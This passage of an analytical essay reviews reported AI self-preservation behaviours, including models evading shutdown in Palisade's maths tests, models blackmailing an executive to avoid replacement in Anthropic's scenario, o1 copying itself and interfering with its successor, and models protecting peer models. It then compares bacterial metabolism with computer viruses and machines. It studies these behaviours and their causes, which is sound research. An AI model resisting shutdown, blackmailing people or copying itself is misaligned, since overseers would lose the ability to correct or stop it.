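(expected value for the goal if the agent continues) − (cost of continuing) > (expected value for the goal if it stops).

Suppose an agent is translating a manual and has four chapters left. Each finished chapter is worth 1 point to it, and it has a 90% chance of finishing each one, so continuing is worth 3.6 points. Running costs it 0.1 points. The table shows how far it prefers continuing to stopping, and how this would change if it also attached 1 point to its own existence, whatever happened to the manual. (All the figures are invented.)

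| Situation | Cares only about the manual | Also values existing |
|---|---|---|
| Four chapters left and nobody else to translate them | +3.5 | +4.5 |
| Four chapters left, and another system would finish each with a 95% chance | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| All chapters finished | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Four chapters left and nobody else, but disobeying a clear order to stop costs 5 points | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The agent that cares only about the manual resists shutdown while the work depends on the agent. Its preference reverses once the work is finished or a better translator is ready to take over, but the agent that values existing still wants to continue in both cases. The two agents behave the same way in the other two situations. Both resist when nobody else can do the work, and both comply when a clear order outweighs everything else, so an agent that obeys such an order might still attach some value to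 existing.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result, which rests on six assumptions that Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under these assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on, and will try to cause its shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen if it is off.

In theory, an agent with an unfinished task has one reason to resist being shut down. Thorstad doubts that this argument tells us much about what a real agent will do, because an agent may have several goals, and one of them may be to respect people's wishes. His dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but it drops the thing when he asks. Similarly, an agent might prefer to finish its task and still stop when someone tells it to. Only experiments can show whether the reason to resist outweighs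 the agent's other goals.

### Palisade's shutdown tests

Palisade Research gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. A model counted as resisting if it prevented this and went on to answer more questions. In the first trials, in May 2025, the researchers didn't tell the models whether to allow the shutdown, and OpenAI's o3 resisted in 79 runs out of 100, according to Chin. When they told it to allow the shutdown, it resisted in 7.

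A larger Palisade study, by Schlatter and colleagues, tested thirteen models. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's message included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A stronger version, which gave the shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction", lowered Grok 4's rate to 2%.

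Other accounts report that Grok 4 resisted almost every time, even after a very clear instruction. The position of the instruction probably explains the difference. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* reports a 97% resistance rate when researchers put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. The instruction was less effective there, which is odd because models are supposed to give the system prompt more authority than a user's message.

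Palisade's preferred explanation, quoted in Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, is that during reinforcement learning some models "learn to prioritize completing 'tasks' over carefully following instructions". Palisade did not conclude that the models wanted to live. Training on maths and coding mostly rewards the right final answer, so a model that gets round obstacles scores well, and a shutdown halfway through a list of problems is an obstacle. On the origin test, this would make the resistance a by-product of selection for finishing tasks.

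### The reply from Google DeepMind

Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suspected a simpler cause. The models had been told to solve the problems and also to allow the shutdown, and they couldn't do both. The researchers built their own version of the test and gave it to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, which is stricter than Palisade's measure. With a simple instruction to allow the shutdown, Gemini complied in 84% of 1,000 runs. When they added that this instruction took priority over everything else, and explained exactly what complying involved, it complied in every run.

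Gemini's written reasoning supports their suspicion. In 89% of the runs where it received the simple instruction but failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. The maths was very easy, so a sudden warning may have looked like the point of the exercise.

The clearer instructions also ended the resistance in o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini. Thorstad notes that the result held even when the researchers said the model would be wiped and replaced by a more capable one.

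Another of their experiments is more useful for telling whether a model resists shutdown to finish its task or because it wants to keep existing. The researchers went back to the original wording and moved the shutdown to after the model had handed in its answers. All three models complied every time. Their situation was like that of the translating agent once it has finished its manual, and the result is what the task explanation predicts. Letting the models choose whether to stop would have been a cleaner test, because a model that attached a little value to continuing might still have obeyed an instruction to shut down.

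Palisade and DeepMind disagree less than the headlines suggested. Both attribute the resistance mainly to an unfinished task, but they disagree about how much resistance remains when the instructions are clear. An agent that obeys a clear instruction may still have reasoned about its task exactly as Omohundro expected. DeepMind's team did not test Grok 4, which resisted more when the instruction came from the more authoritative place, and confusion about priorities is a poor explanation for that behavior. The psychologist Peter J. Marshall, whose essay Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* reports in Romanian, calls the remaining resistance an open question.

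### Anthropic's tests of models facing replacement

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several companies. Each model worked as an assistant with access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, wrote messages threatening to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Instructing the models not to blackmail anyone made these threats rarer but did not stop them.

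The researchers had deliberately removed the milder options, so the scenario shows what a model may do under pressure, not how often agents behave this way in actual use. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the scenario was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers.

In one variation, Anthropic's researchers gave the models no particular goal, and the emails said that the replacement would have the same priorities as the model it replaced. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. This is hard to explain as instrumental self-preservation, in which a model protects itself in order to complete a task, since the replacement could do whatever the old model would have done.

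Some of the models, however, doubted the emails. If the translating agent believed that its successor had only a 50% chance of finishing each chapter, stopping would be worth 2 points and continuing 3.5, so it would resist again without placing any value on existing. Other models reasoned that they had been good for the company, so their shutdown must be bad for it, and some simply wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic's researchers could not say how much of the resistance came from a desire to continue, from bad reasoning or from suspicion of the set-up, and thought it was probably a mixture.

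Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed this study in October along with 18 others. They call the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", which is a judgement about the quality of the evidence, not a probability. In Anthropic's scenario, harm was the only way for the model to keep its goal, so the test may have measured problem-solving. The other study they used for self-preservation had a similar weakness, since the behaviour became much rarer when the researchers removed explicit information about the threat. Role-playing and instruction-following could explain both sets of results. The review only covers models up to mid-2025 and doesn't assess Palisade's thirteen-model study, which came out after the review's search ended in August 2025.

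### Stories about artificial intelligence

In May 2026, Anthropic returned to the blackmail results in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in that training. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of an agent using tools. They think that, in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it in the usual way for such stories. Many of the stories it had learned from were science fiction about badly behaved machines.

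Researchers trained a model on invented stories in which an AI behaves well. The stories weren't about blackmail or the test scenarios, but they lowered the rate of bad behaviour. In the largest version, which combined such stories with documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a related test, about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A model protecting itself would have no obvious reason to do more for a character with another name, but a model continuing a story might well do so. The sabotage test wasn't about shutdown, so it is only indirect evidence about why models resist it.

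Alternatively, the stories might have taught the model that other things matter more than its own survival, as stories sometimes teach people. A fall in blackmail would then show that the model had better priorities, but not whether survival was one of them.

The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the original test. Haiku 4.5's score means little because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios very like the test. Sonnet 4.5 had the same training, and Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved in less familiar situations much more often than later models.

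A model can also learn to argue for its survival from ordinary text. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on sample answers that treated continued operation as worth preserving. One answer, to the question "Are you alive?", denied being alive in the biological sense but explained that a shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers tested the models in 36 conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar threats, with a second model asking the questions and a third scoring the transcripts. The models trained on the fullest answers defended themselves the most. They gave specific and sensible reasons for staying on, but a reader of the conversations alone would not know that the researchers had supplied reasons of the same kind in training.

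Imitation of human writing is unlikely to be the whole cause, though. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human ratings of their answers. That training comes after a model has learned to continue text. However, Perez's team used questionnaires, and the mimicry argument is a reason to distrust models' answers about shutdown.

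### Copying as a way to survive

An agent might survive a shutdown by copying itself first. A group at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in 2024 and 2025 that some models could make working copies of themselves without human help. In the first experiments, the researchers asked for the copies. The later paper also described a few cases in which a model copied itself without an explicit instruction.

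A model that copies itself on request shows that it can do so, but not whether it would do so unprompted. Uuk and colleagues treat the 2025 study as evidence of ability, but note that it left out parts of the process that a model would have to manage outside a laboratory. They call the evidence on copying "speculative" because the 2025 study conflicts with one by Black and colleagues, which found that models still failed at some of the necessary steps. The worms of 2026 have since removed much of the doubt about ability, but researchers had assigned them to spread.

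Apollo Research, another safety group, saw copying that nobody had requested. It gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it find messages saying it would soon be replaced. Chin reports that o1 tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2% of the tests. When the researchers removed the strong wording, o1 tried to work against its developers much less often. A copy would have kept pursuing the assigned goal after the original was replaced, so o1 had an instrumental reason to make one. If a model copied itself even though the copy would do a very different job, that would be stronger evidence that it valued its own survival.

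### The four explanations compared

A model could resist shutdown because its task is unfinished, its instructions are unclear, it is imitating human writing about death and dangerous machines, or it values its existence. More than one of these causes could apply to the same model.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Resistance ends when the task is done or another system can do it | It ended after the task in the three models DeepMind tested. Most models in Anthropic's test still resisted a replacement with the same priorities |
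| Unclear instructions | Resistance ends when the order of priority is clear | It ended in DeepMind's three models. In Grok 4 it fell to 2% or rose to 97%, depending on where the instruction appeared |
| Imitation | Resistance depends on how much the situation resembles a story, and on which stories the model has learned | Stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail |
| Valuing existence | Resistance continues after the task, even with an equally good replacement and clear instructions, unless something matters more | DeepMind found none after the task, but had told the models to stop. Anthropic's result fits, but so do distrust and imitation |

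Task completion is the best-supported explanation for resistance in the maths tests, where unclear instructions worsen the conflict between finishing the task and allowing shutdown. Neither factor explains the blackmail scenario as well, and there is more direct evidence for imitation there. The explanation that models value their own existence is the hardest of the four to test, because it predicts resistance in nearly every situation where the others do. It also doesn't firmly predict when an instruction would outweigh survival, so compliance can't refute it.

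Researchers have begun to design tests that hold the task constant. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes one by Migliarini and colleagues, in which a model assesses the same software upgrade twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. If its advice is based only on the work, it should be the same both times. A model that invents switching costs when it would be replaced, but dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement, is favouring itself.

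This is a better test than asking a model how it feels about being replaced, because the bias appears in a comparison that the model doesn't see. But people also exaggerate the drawbacks of replacing them, and a model playing the old system may write what a person in that position would. Researchers could check this by giving the model the role of a human manager who is about to lose her job to a rival. If it exaggerated just as much on her behalf, the role would be enough to explain the bias, without assuming that the model was protecting itself.

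Models have also acted to protect other models, which researchers at the University of California call peer preservation. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest that models may have picked this up from human writing, in which people often try to save loved ones and sometimes strangers. They also suggest a general aversion to harming other agents. A model's concern for its own existence doesn't explain why it would protect a different model. The finding doesn't rule out such concern, since someone who values her own life may also protect other people. But some behaviour that looks like self-preservation could be part of a broader habit of objecting when any system is about to be switched off.

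### What "never again" adds

TRT World's *Advanced AI models show "survival-like" behaviours, researchers warn* reports that the models Palisade tested resisted more often when told that, after a shutdown, "you will never run again". This looks like the best evidence that a model understands its own end, since the minimal concept of death requires an expectation that lost functions won't return. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports that the researchers wondered about the phrase's dramatic wording. The wording may matter because fictional characters who are told such things usually resist.

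The task explanation predicts the same effect without assuming that the agent understands death or draws on any story. If the translating agent will restart on Monday, it can finish the manual then, so a shutdown only delays the work. If it will never run again, and nobody else will do the work, the four chapters are lost. An agent that cared only about the manual should therefore resist permanent shutdown more than a pause. We could attribute the effect to something else only if the phrase still made a difference after the task was finished.

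DeepMind's test also told models that they would be wiped and replaced, which implies a permanent shutdown. When the instructions were clear, the models complied as reliably as they had without that information. If they did recognize that the shutdown was permanent, that wasn't enough to override the instruction.

An experimenter could separate the effects of permanence and drama by varying each independently after the agent's work was done. One notice might state in plain technical language that the storage holding this instance would be erased at five o'clock and that no backup existed. Another might describe a temporary shutdown dramatically, announcing that darkness was about to fall and the agent's voice would be silent until Monday morning. A model that understood permanence should resist the first notice more, while a model that was following the pattern of stories should resist the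 second more. In a harder version, the notice would not mention permanence, and the model would have to infer it from a maintenance schedule and a list of deleted backups.

The "you" in "you will never run again" is also ambiguous. Palisade threatened to shut down one test computer while o3 was answering many other people's questions elsewhere. A model that understood its situation might care about losing the present conversation, but it would know that the shutdown wouldn't end o3. The experimenter could tell the model that its weights would stay in use and that its notes from the session were safe. If it still resisted just as often, its resistance would have little to do with what it was about to lose.

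## Bacteria and machines with a body to maintain

Unlike o3, a bacterium has no stored copy of itself to restart from. It has no brain and can't plan as the worms of 2026 could, but it must keep replacing its own parts or it dies. Some philosophers and biologists think this gives even a bacterium a stake in its own existence, meaning that it matters to the bacterium whether it continues. If they are right, a bacterium has a stake that a computer virus lacks.

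### How a bacterium finds food

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims by rotating six to eight long filaments called flagella. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* describes two kinds of movement. When the flagella turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that drives the cell forward in a fairly straight run, lasting about a second on average. When they turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, which leaves it facing a new direction. The cell can't steer, but it tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, so its runs towards food last longer. Biologists call this behaviour chemotaxis.

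The cell therefore needs to detect that the concentration is rising. *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Macnab and Koshland, 1972) explained why comparing the concentrations at its front and back would hardly work. Bacteria respond strongly to a gradient so gentle that the concentration takes 20 millimetres to fall to about a third. The concentration differs by only one part in 10,000 between the two ends of a cell, which are two thousandths of a millimetre apart. At low concentrations, only about 60 molecules may be near each end, and chance makes that number vary by about 8, or 13%, which is far more than the difference the cell would have to detect.

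Macnab and Koshland tested whether bacteria compare concentrations over time instead. They used a fast mixing device to move *Salmonella*, in about a fifth of a second, from one uniform concentration of serine, an amino acid that attracts them, to another. The concentration was then the same everywhere, so a cell that compared its two ends would have found no difference. But cells that had gone from no serine to 0.76 millimolar swam unusually smoothly, and after some changes of concentration this lasted up to five minutes. Cells that had dropped from 1 to 0.24 millimolar tumbled constantly and took about 12 seconds to recover. Two observers who didn't know which change the cells had been through identified it correctly in all 15 cases. Macnab and Koshland concluded that bacteria have a rudimentary "memory".

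In *E. coli* this memory goes back about four seconds. According to *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, the cell in effect takes the concentration over the past second and subtracts the concentration over the three seconds before. Suppose that the readings in four successive seconds are 100, 101, 102 and 103. The latest is 103 and the earlier ones average 101, so the difference is +2 and the cell is less likely to tumble. If the reading stays at 103, the difference soon falls to zero and the cell tumbles at its usual rate, however much food surrounds it. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024) defines the signal that matters as

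*s*(*t*) = d/d*t* log *c*(*t*),

where *c* is the concentration. Because of the logarithm, a rise from 100 to 101 counts as much as a rise from 1,000 to 1,010.

The memory consists of chemical tags. When an attractant stays at a high level, the cell adds tags to its receptors, making them less sensitive, as *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* explains, so the tags reflect the recent past. Mutants that cannot add or remove the tags still respond to the past second but no longer compare it with what came before. A much longer memory would be of little use, because water molecules jostle the cell and can turn it by as much as 90° in ten seconds, making old readings a poor guide to the direction it is facing.

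Biologists long believed that this system worked close to the physical limits of sensing. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026) reports that Henry Mattingly and colleagues now think cells fail to use most of the information that reaches them, and that an ideal cell would drift towards food a few times faster. According to *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026), the system still works because much of the noise averages out over time.

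### Whether it swims because the food feeds it

Early experiments suggested that *E. coli* would fail the flexibility test. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) reviews experiments from the 1960s by Julius Adler, who found that the bacterium swims towards some chemicals it cannot use and ignores others that it uses extensively. Its response depended on whether a molecule excited its receptors. In this respect *E. coli* did no better than Conficker, which used programs' names to decide which ones to shut down.

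Another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, matches its swimming more closely to its needs. It isn't attracted to close chemical relatives of its food that it cannot use. When experimenters stopped it from using one food, it no longer swam towards that food but still swam towards others. When it already had something else to live on, it stopped swimming towards any of the attractants tested. Later researchers found signs of similar behaviour in *E. coli*, including attraction to glycerol, which Adler had reported it ignored.

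These bacteria come closer than any computer virus from before 2026 to adjusting their behaviour according to whether it helps them survive, but they probably don't represent survival as an outcome. Their swimming responds to how much energy they are producing now. That is a good guide to survival, but responding to it doesn't involve predicting or comparing possible futures.

### The argument from metabolism

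The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that what an organism has to do to exist is more important than how cleverly it does it. A stone remains the same stone by keeping the same matter, but an organism's matter is always breaking down and passing out of it, so it has to take in more and build it into itself. Jonas wrote that "the organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence", a line the neuroscientist Anil Seth quotes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). Jonas thought that an organism's existence matters to the organism itself because it can fail to keep going.

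The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described the process more exactly and called it autopoiesis, or self-production. In an autopoietic system, a network of processes continually regenerates the system's components and maintains a boundary around it. A cell's reactions make its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals together. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own components. Maturana and Varela originally regarded purposes as part of an observer's description, not as something self-production gave living things, though Varela later moved closer to Jonas's view.

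Ezequiel Di Paolo, one of Egbert's co-authors, saw a gap in the argument. A system either produces itself or doesn't, so by that standard alone a starving cell is as well off as a well-fed one until it dies. He therefore added adaptivity, the capacity to respond when things are getting worse, before it is too late. Egbert and colleagues describe this as keeping essential variables, such as temperature or acidity, within the limits the organism can survive.

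They built a simulation of about the simplest creature that could do this. Each simulated bacterium contains a catalyst that gradually breaks down but also uses energy and raw material to make more of itself. The more catalyst the bacterium has, the more often it tumbles, so it stays roughly where it is when its metabolism is going well and swims off when it isn't, even though it has no separate sensor for food.

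In *Mind in Life* (2007), the philosopher Evan Thompson used bacteria to explain what he calls sense-making. Sugar is only a molecule until there is an organism that can live on it. Thompson says that when a bacterium swims towards sugar, it treats the sugar as good for itself, rather than for a designer or an observer. Adler's results don't refute this, because an organism can be wrong about what is good for it, just as people like saccharin, which gives them no energy either.

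A bacterium's metabolism keeps that individual cell alive whether or not it ever divides, whereas a Tierran program's functions gave it at most an interest in being copied.

### A computer virus beside a bacterium

Spafford pointed out that a virus has no metabolism of its own. On Jonas's view, that is only one of several things it lacks.

| | Bacterium | Computer virus |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Extracts it from food | The computer supplies it |
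| Boundary | Makes and maintains a membrane | The operating system keeps track of where the file begins and ends |
| Repair | Replaces damaged parts continually | Disks and memory correct most errors, and very few viruses repair their own code |
| Copying | Uses its own machinery to copy its DNA and build a second cell | Contains the instructions, which the computer carries out |
| Doing nothing at room temperature | Uses up its reserves and eventually dies | Stays the same for as long as the disk does |
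| After a complete stop | Often dies, unless frozen or dormant | Carries on from the same instruction |

The contrast seems clearest in the effect of a pause. Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, notes that a microsecond or a million years could pass between two steps of an algorithm and it would still be the same computation. Someone could suspend a computer with a virus in memory, save its exact state, and resume it years later, and the virus would need no instructions to make up for the lost time.

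But bacteria can survive long pauses too. Laboratories keep *E. coli* in freezers for decades and revive it, and some other species form spores that do almost nothing for years. A test that ruled out anything that can be paused would also rule out a frozen bacterium.

Bacteria and computer viruses differ more clearly in what they must do while active. A thawed bacterium must immediately go back to taking in food and replacing what breaks down, while a computer virus can run for a month without having to do anything to hold itself together. The virus may hide from a scanner, but if nobody were looking for it, it could do nothing and last just as long.

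The Existential Worm is a harder case because its segments replaced lost ones. If the worm was the whole set of segments, it maintained itself somewhat as a body does. But without its self-destruct timer, and on a network that nobody disturbed, it would have had no lost segments to replace. It also took over existing computers and never made or repaired one.

### Biological viruses

Biological viruses complicate the comparison because they evolved, as bacteria did, but lack a metabolism, as computer viruses do. T4, a virus that infects *E. coli*, has a protein shell with genes inside and a tail for injecting them. Outside a cell, it doesn't feed, grow or repair itself. In 1935 the chemist Wendell Stanley even crystallised a plant virus, and the crystals could still cause infection. Yet nobody designed T4. Its tail is there because it helped earlier viruses get their genes into bacteria, so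 the tail has a function in Millikan's sense.

*Similarities and Dissimilarities of Computer Viruses and Biological Viruses* (Korthof, 2006) lists 22 similarities. For example, many computer viruses infect a file only once, and Korthof says that biological viruses do not reinfect the same cell. He notes that neither kind is alive by the biologist Tibor Gánti's definition, which requires a metabolism. One difference he lists is that people create computer viruses, while biological viruses evolve.

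*Reproducer Classification Using the Theory of Affordances* (Webster and Malcolm, 2007) describes more precisely how much each virus depends on its host. Webster and Malcolm say that reproduction requires a description of the thing to be copied and a mechanism that turns the description into offspring. They classify reproducers by which of these each one supplies for itself.

| | Supplies the whole mechanism | Needs help with the mechanism |
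|---|---|---|
| Supplies its own description | Type I: organisms, von Neumann's self-copying machine | Type II: T4 |
| Needs help with the description | Type III: a compiler that receives its own source code | Type IV: a page in a photocopier |

T4 carries its own description and injects it into the bacterium, which does the rest. Webster and Malcolm's example of a computer virus is Type III if only the file store counts as outside help. It is Type IV, like the photocopied page, if the operating system also counts as outside help rather than as part of the virus's world. Ackley and Spafford had much the same disagreement about whether the program or the computer uses the energy.

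Webster and Malcolm say that a virus needs help with its own description, even though its code is that description, because their virus has to use the system to find out which file it is in before it can read itself. A virus built like a quine, with its text stored inside it, wouldn't need that step.

They also conjecture that every reproducer becomes Type I when combined with whatever helps it. T4 and an infected bacterium, for example, together have both the description and the mechanism. This could support the argument that T4 has a metabolism, namely the infected cell's, and some biologists do regard the infected cell as the living form of a virus. Even if the cell is T4's body, though, T4 uses it to make copies of itself, then destroys it after about half an hour by bursting it and releasing them.

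The classification is about reproduction, so it doesn't show whether something has a stake in existing. Von Neumann's machine is Type I, but it never has to maintain itself because it exists on a grid where nothing decays. A mule has to maintain itself but usually can't reproduce. A future computer virus that needed no help to copy itself would still lack the kind of stake Jonas thought important. T4 lacks it too, which suggests that natural selection alone isn't enough to produce it.

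### Machines with something to lose

If a stake comes from having a body that can fail, engineers might be able to build a machine that has a stake. The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose this in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They point out that researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but don't ask whose goals they are. Homeostasis means keeping internal conditions within the limits needed to go on existing. A machine designed around it would have a goal of its own, and they think it might develop something like feelings to guide it.

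Man and Damasio want the machine to be vulnerable. People normally keep a robot's wires connected and its temperature right, so the robot doesn't have to monitor its own condition. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* instead describes a soft robot with embedded sensors that could detect a cut in its skin and start a repair. It might also learn ways to protect itself that nobody had programmed. To keep such a robot from harming people, Man and Damasio suggest linking its feelings to the feelings of others, which would work only if the robot could already feel.

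Engineers have since put parts of this idea into practice. In 2022 Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven described a neural network that sorted pictures of digits or clothing. Its classifications could raise or lower the rate at which its artificial neurons learned, so they affected its ability to make later ones. It performed better than an ordinary network when the correct labels kept changing. In 2025 a team at Columbia University described robots made of bars with magnetic ends, which could grow by attaching bars from their surroundings or from other robots. People had manufactured every bar, however, and neither system makes its own components the way a bacterium does.

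Xenobots, which the biologist Michael Levin and others make from frog cells, come closer. They move and behave in ways frog cells normally don't, and their cells constantly maintain themselves. But their makers rearranged existing cells and did not create them. Seth thinks synthetic biology comes nearest to designing a system that produces itself, but still falls short because it starts with cells that already do.

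### Seth's case for linking consciousness to life

Seth offers a reason to think that consciousness depends on having the kind of stake Jonas describes. He starts from the theory that the brain constantly guesses at the causes of the signals it receives and corrects its guesses when they are wrong. Some of these guesses are about conditions inside the body, such as heart rate or blood oxygen. The brain predicts what these levels should be and acts to keep them there. Seth thinks that emotions and moods are how this regulation feels, which would explain why they feel good or bad, whereas seeing a cup need not.

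Each neuron also has to keep itself alive. Seth cites research by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels suggesting that some neurons fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals. If so, a brain's signalling is not separate from its upkeep in the way a program is separate from its computer. Seth concludes that probably only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He admits that he has no decisive argument and that his is a minority view.

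If he is right, feelings developed to regulate a kind of body that an agent arguing against its own deletion doesn't have. But his argument takes many steps to get from bacteria to brains, and critics have objected to several of them.

### Whether a stake requires feeling

Most researchers don't think that bacteria feel anything. If they are right, a bacterium can have a stake in existing without valuing its existence, and giving a machine a similar stake would not be enough to make it care. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) attributes to Thompson the view that self-production implies consciousness. In *Mind in Life*, however, Thompson thought a single cell was unlikely to have experiences, and suggested that having them required a nervous system. Seth doesn't say what separates conscious living things from the rest.

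The biochemist Nick Lane is more willing to attribute feeling to bacteria. He points to the voltage across a bacterium's membrane, which its metabolism maintains and which reflects the cell's overall condition. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that when the cell's energy runs low, the electric field across the membrane changes and thousands of proteins there change shape at once, so the cell doesn't need a gauge. Lane also proposes that anaesthetics work by disrupting related processes in mitochondria, the structures that descend from bacteria and produce most of our cells' energy.

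That proposal can be tested, but confirming it wouldn't show that bacteria feel. Cutting the power stops a computer from playing chess, but that doesn't mean electricity plays chess. Similarly, bacteria may have processes that human consciousness needs without being conscious. What we know about chemotaxis doesn't support Lane either, since receptors, tags and a four-second comparison explain the swimming without any reference to feeling. This doesn't rule feeling out, because a complete account of a mouse's neurons might not include it either. But bacteria show hardly any of the other markers of sentience, many of which are found in mice.

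### Whether metabolism is necessary

Functionalists hold that a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Seth replies that a simulated rainstorm gets nothing wet. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a LessWrong discussion, answers that a simulated calculator does add. Seth accepts that simulating a computation produces the computation, so the dispute is about whether consciousness is more like addition or more like rain. Both examples are correct, but neither settles that question.

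Functionalists often imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. If her behaviour never changed, it would be strange if her consciousness had faded. Seth thinks this thought experiment fails at the start, because if a neuron fires to clear its own waste, a chip that replaced it would need a metabolism too. A functionalist can reply that the chip only has to fire when the neuron would have, and could calculate when to fire without producing any waste. The research on neurons makes the replacement much harder to build, but doesn't show that it would leave out anything that matters to experience.

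Other critics accept much of what Seth says about living things but doubt that it applies only to them. Kleiner's *Defining Biological Naturalism* argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to life. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) suggests that a system has to be an individual in terms of the information it carries forward, whatever it is made of. Agüera y Arcas, whose team found replicators in random code, goes further and regards life itself as computational. On his view, a program could be conscious even if consciousness requires life. But his replicators copied themselves without having to maintain themselves, so they are alive in a sense that Jonas would have thought insufficient.

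The most useful evidence would come from changing a brain's metabolism while keeping its signals exactly the same, then finding out whether experience changed. Nobody can do this now. Even if someone could, the person would give the same report whether or not her experience had changed, because her signals would be the same.

### Whether a simulated energy budget is a real stake

A programmer can easily give a program an energy budget. The experimenters who penalised evolved programs for each step they used did something similar. The programmer could also add a rule that deletes any program whose energy reaches zero. A program would then have to earn energy to keep running, and it might behave much like a hungry animal.

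*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) considers a related suggestion, that data centres have a metabolism because they consume energy. It replies that an organism's drive to survive is its own, while people impose an AI's goals on it. This objection is incomplete, since Dennett would say that genes imposed our goals on us. The more important difference is that a bacterium uses energy to make the parts that obtain more energy. A data centre's electricity runs its processors, but technicians replace them when they fail.

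A programmer can also remove the danger from a simulation without changing anything else. In Egbert and colleagues' model, the catalyst breaks down because the program includes a rate of decay. If someone set that rate to zero, the simulated bacterium would never decay, and the computer would work as before. Nobody can do this to a living cell, because its decay isn't a separate rule that somebody added.

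Behaviour alone would not show whether a system's need is real. A program trained to keep its energy count high would probably keep doing so after the programmer deleted the rule that made the count matter. *E. coli*, which really does need food, also swims towards chemicals that do it no good.

Robots fall between the two. A robot stops when its battery runs out, even without a rule that makes it stop, but recharging restores it as it was, so this is more like a pause than a death. A soft robot whose body dried out and tore unless it kept finding material to mend itself would have more to lose. If it also made the parts that did the mending, it would meet Jonas's condition fairly well.

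Adding an energy budget to the simulated bacterium doesn't establish that there is anyone for danger to threaten. A functionalist may object that the bacterium can't change its own rate of decay, so within the simulation its danger is as inescapable as real danger. The rules do limit how well it can behave, but a character in a novel can't escape the plot either, and we don't think that anyone is in danger there. Whether the simulated bacterium is different depends on whether someone is already there to be threatened.
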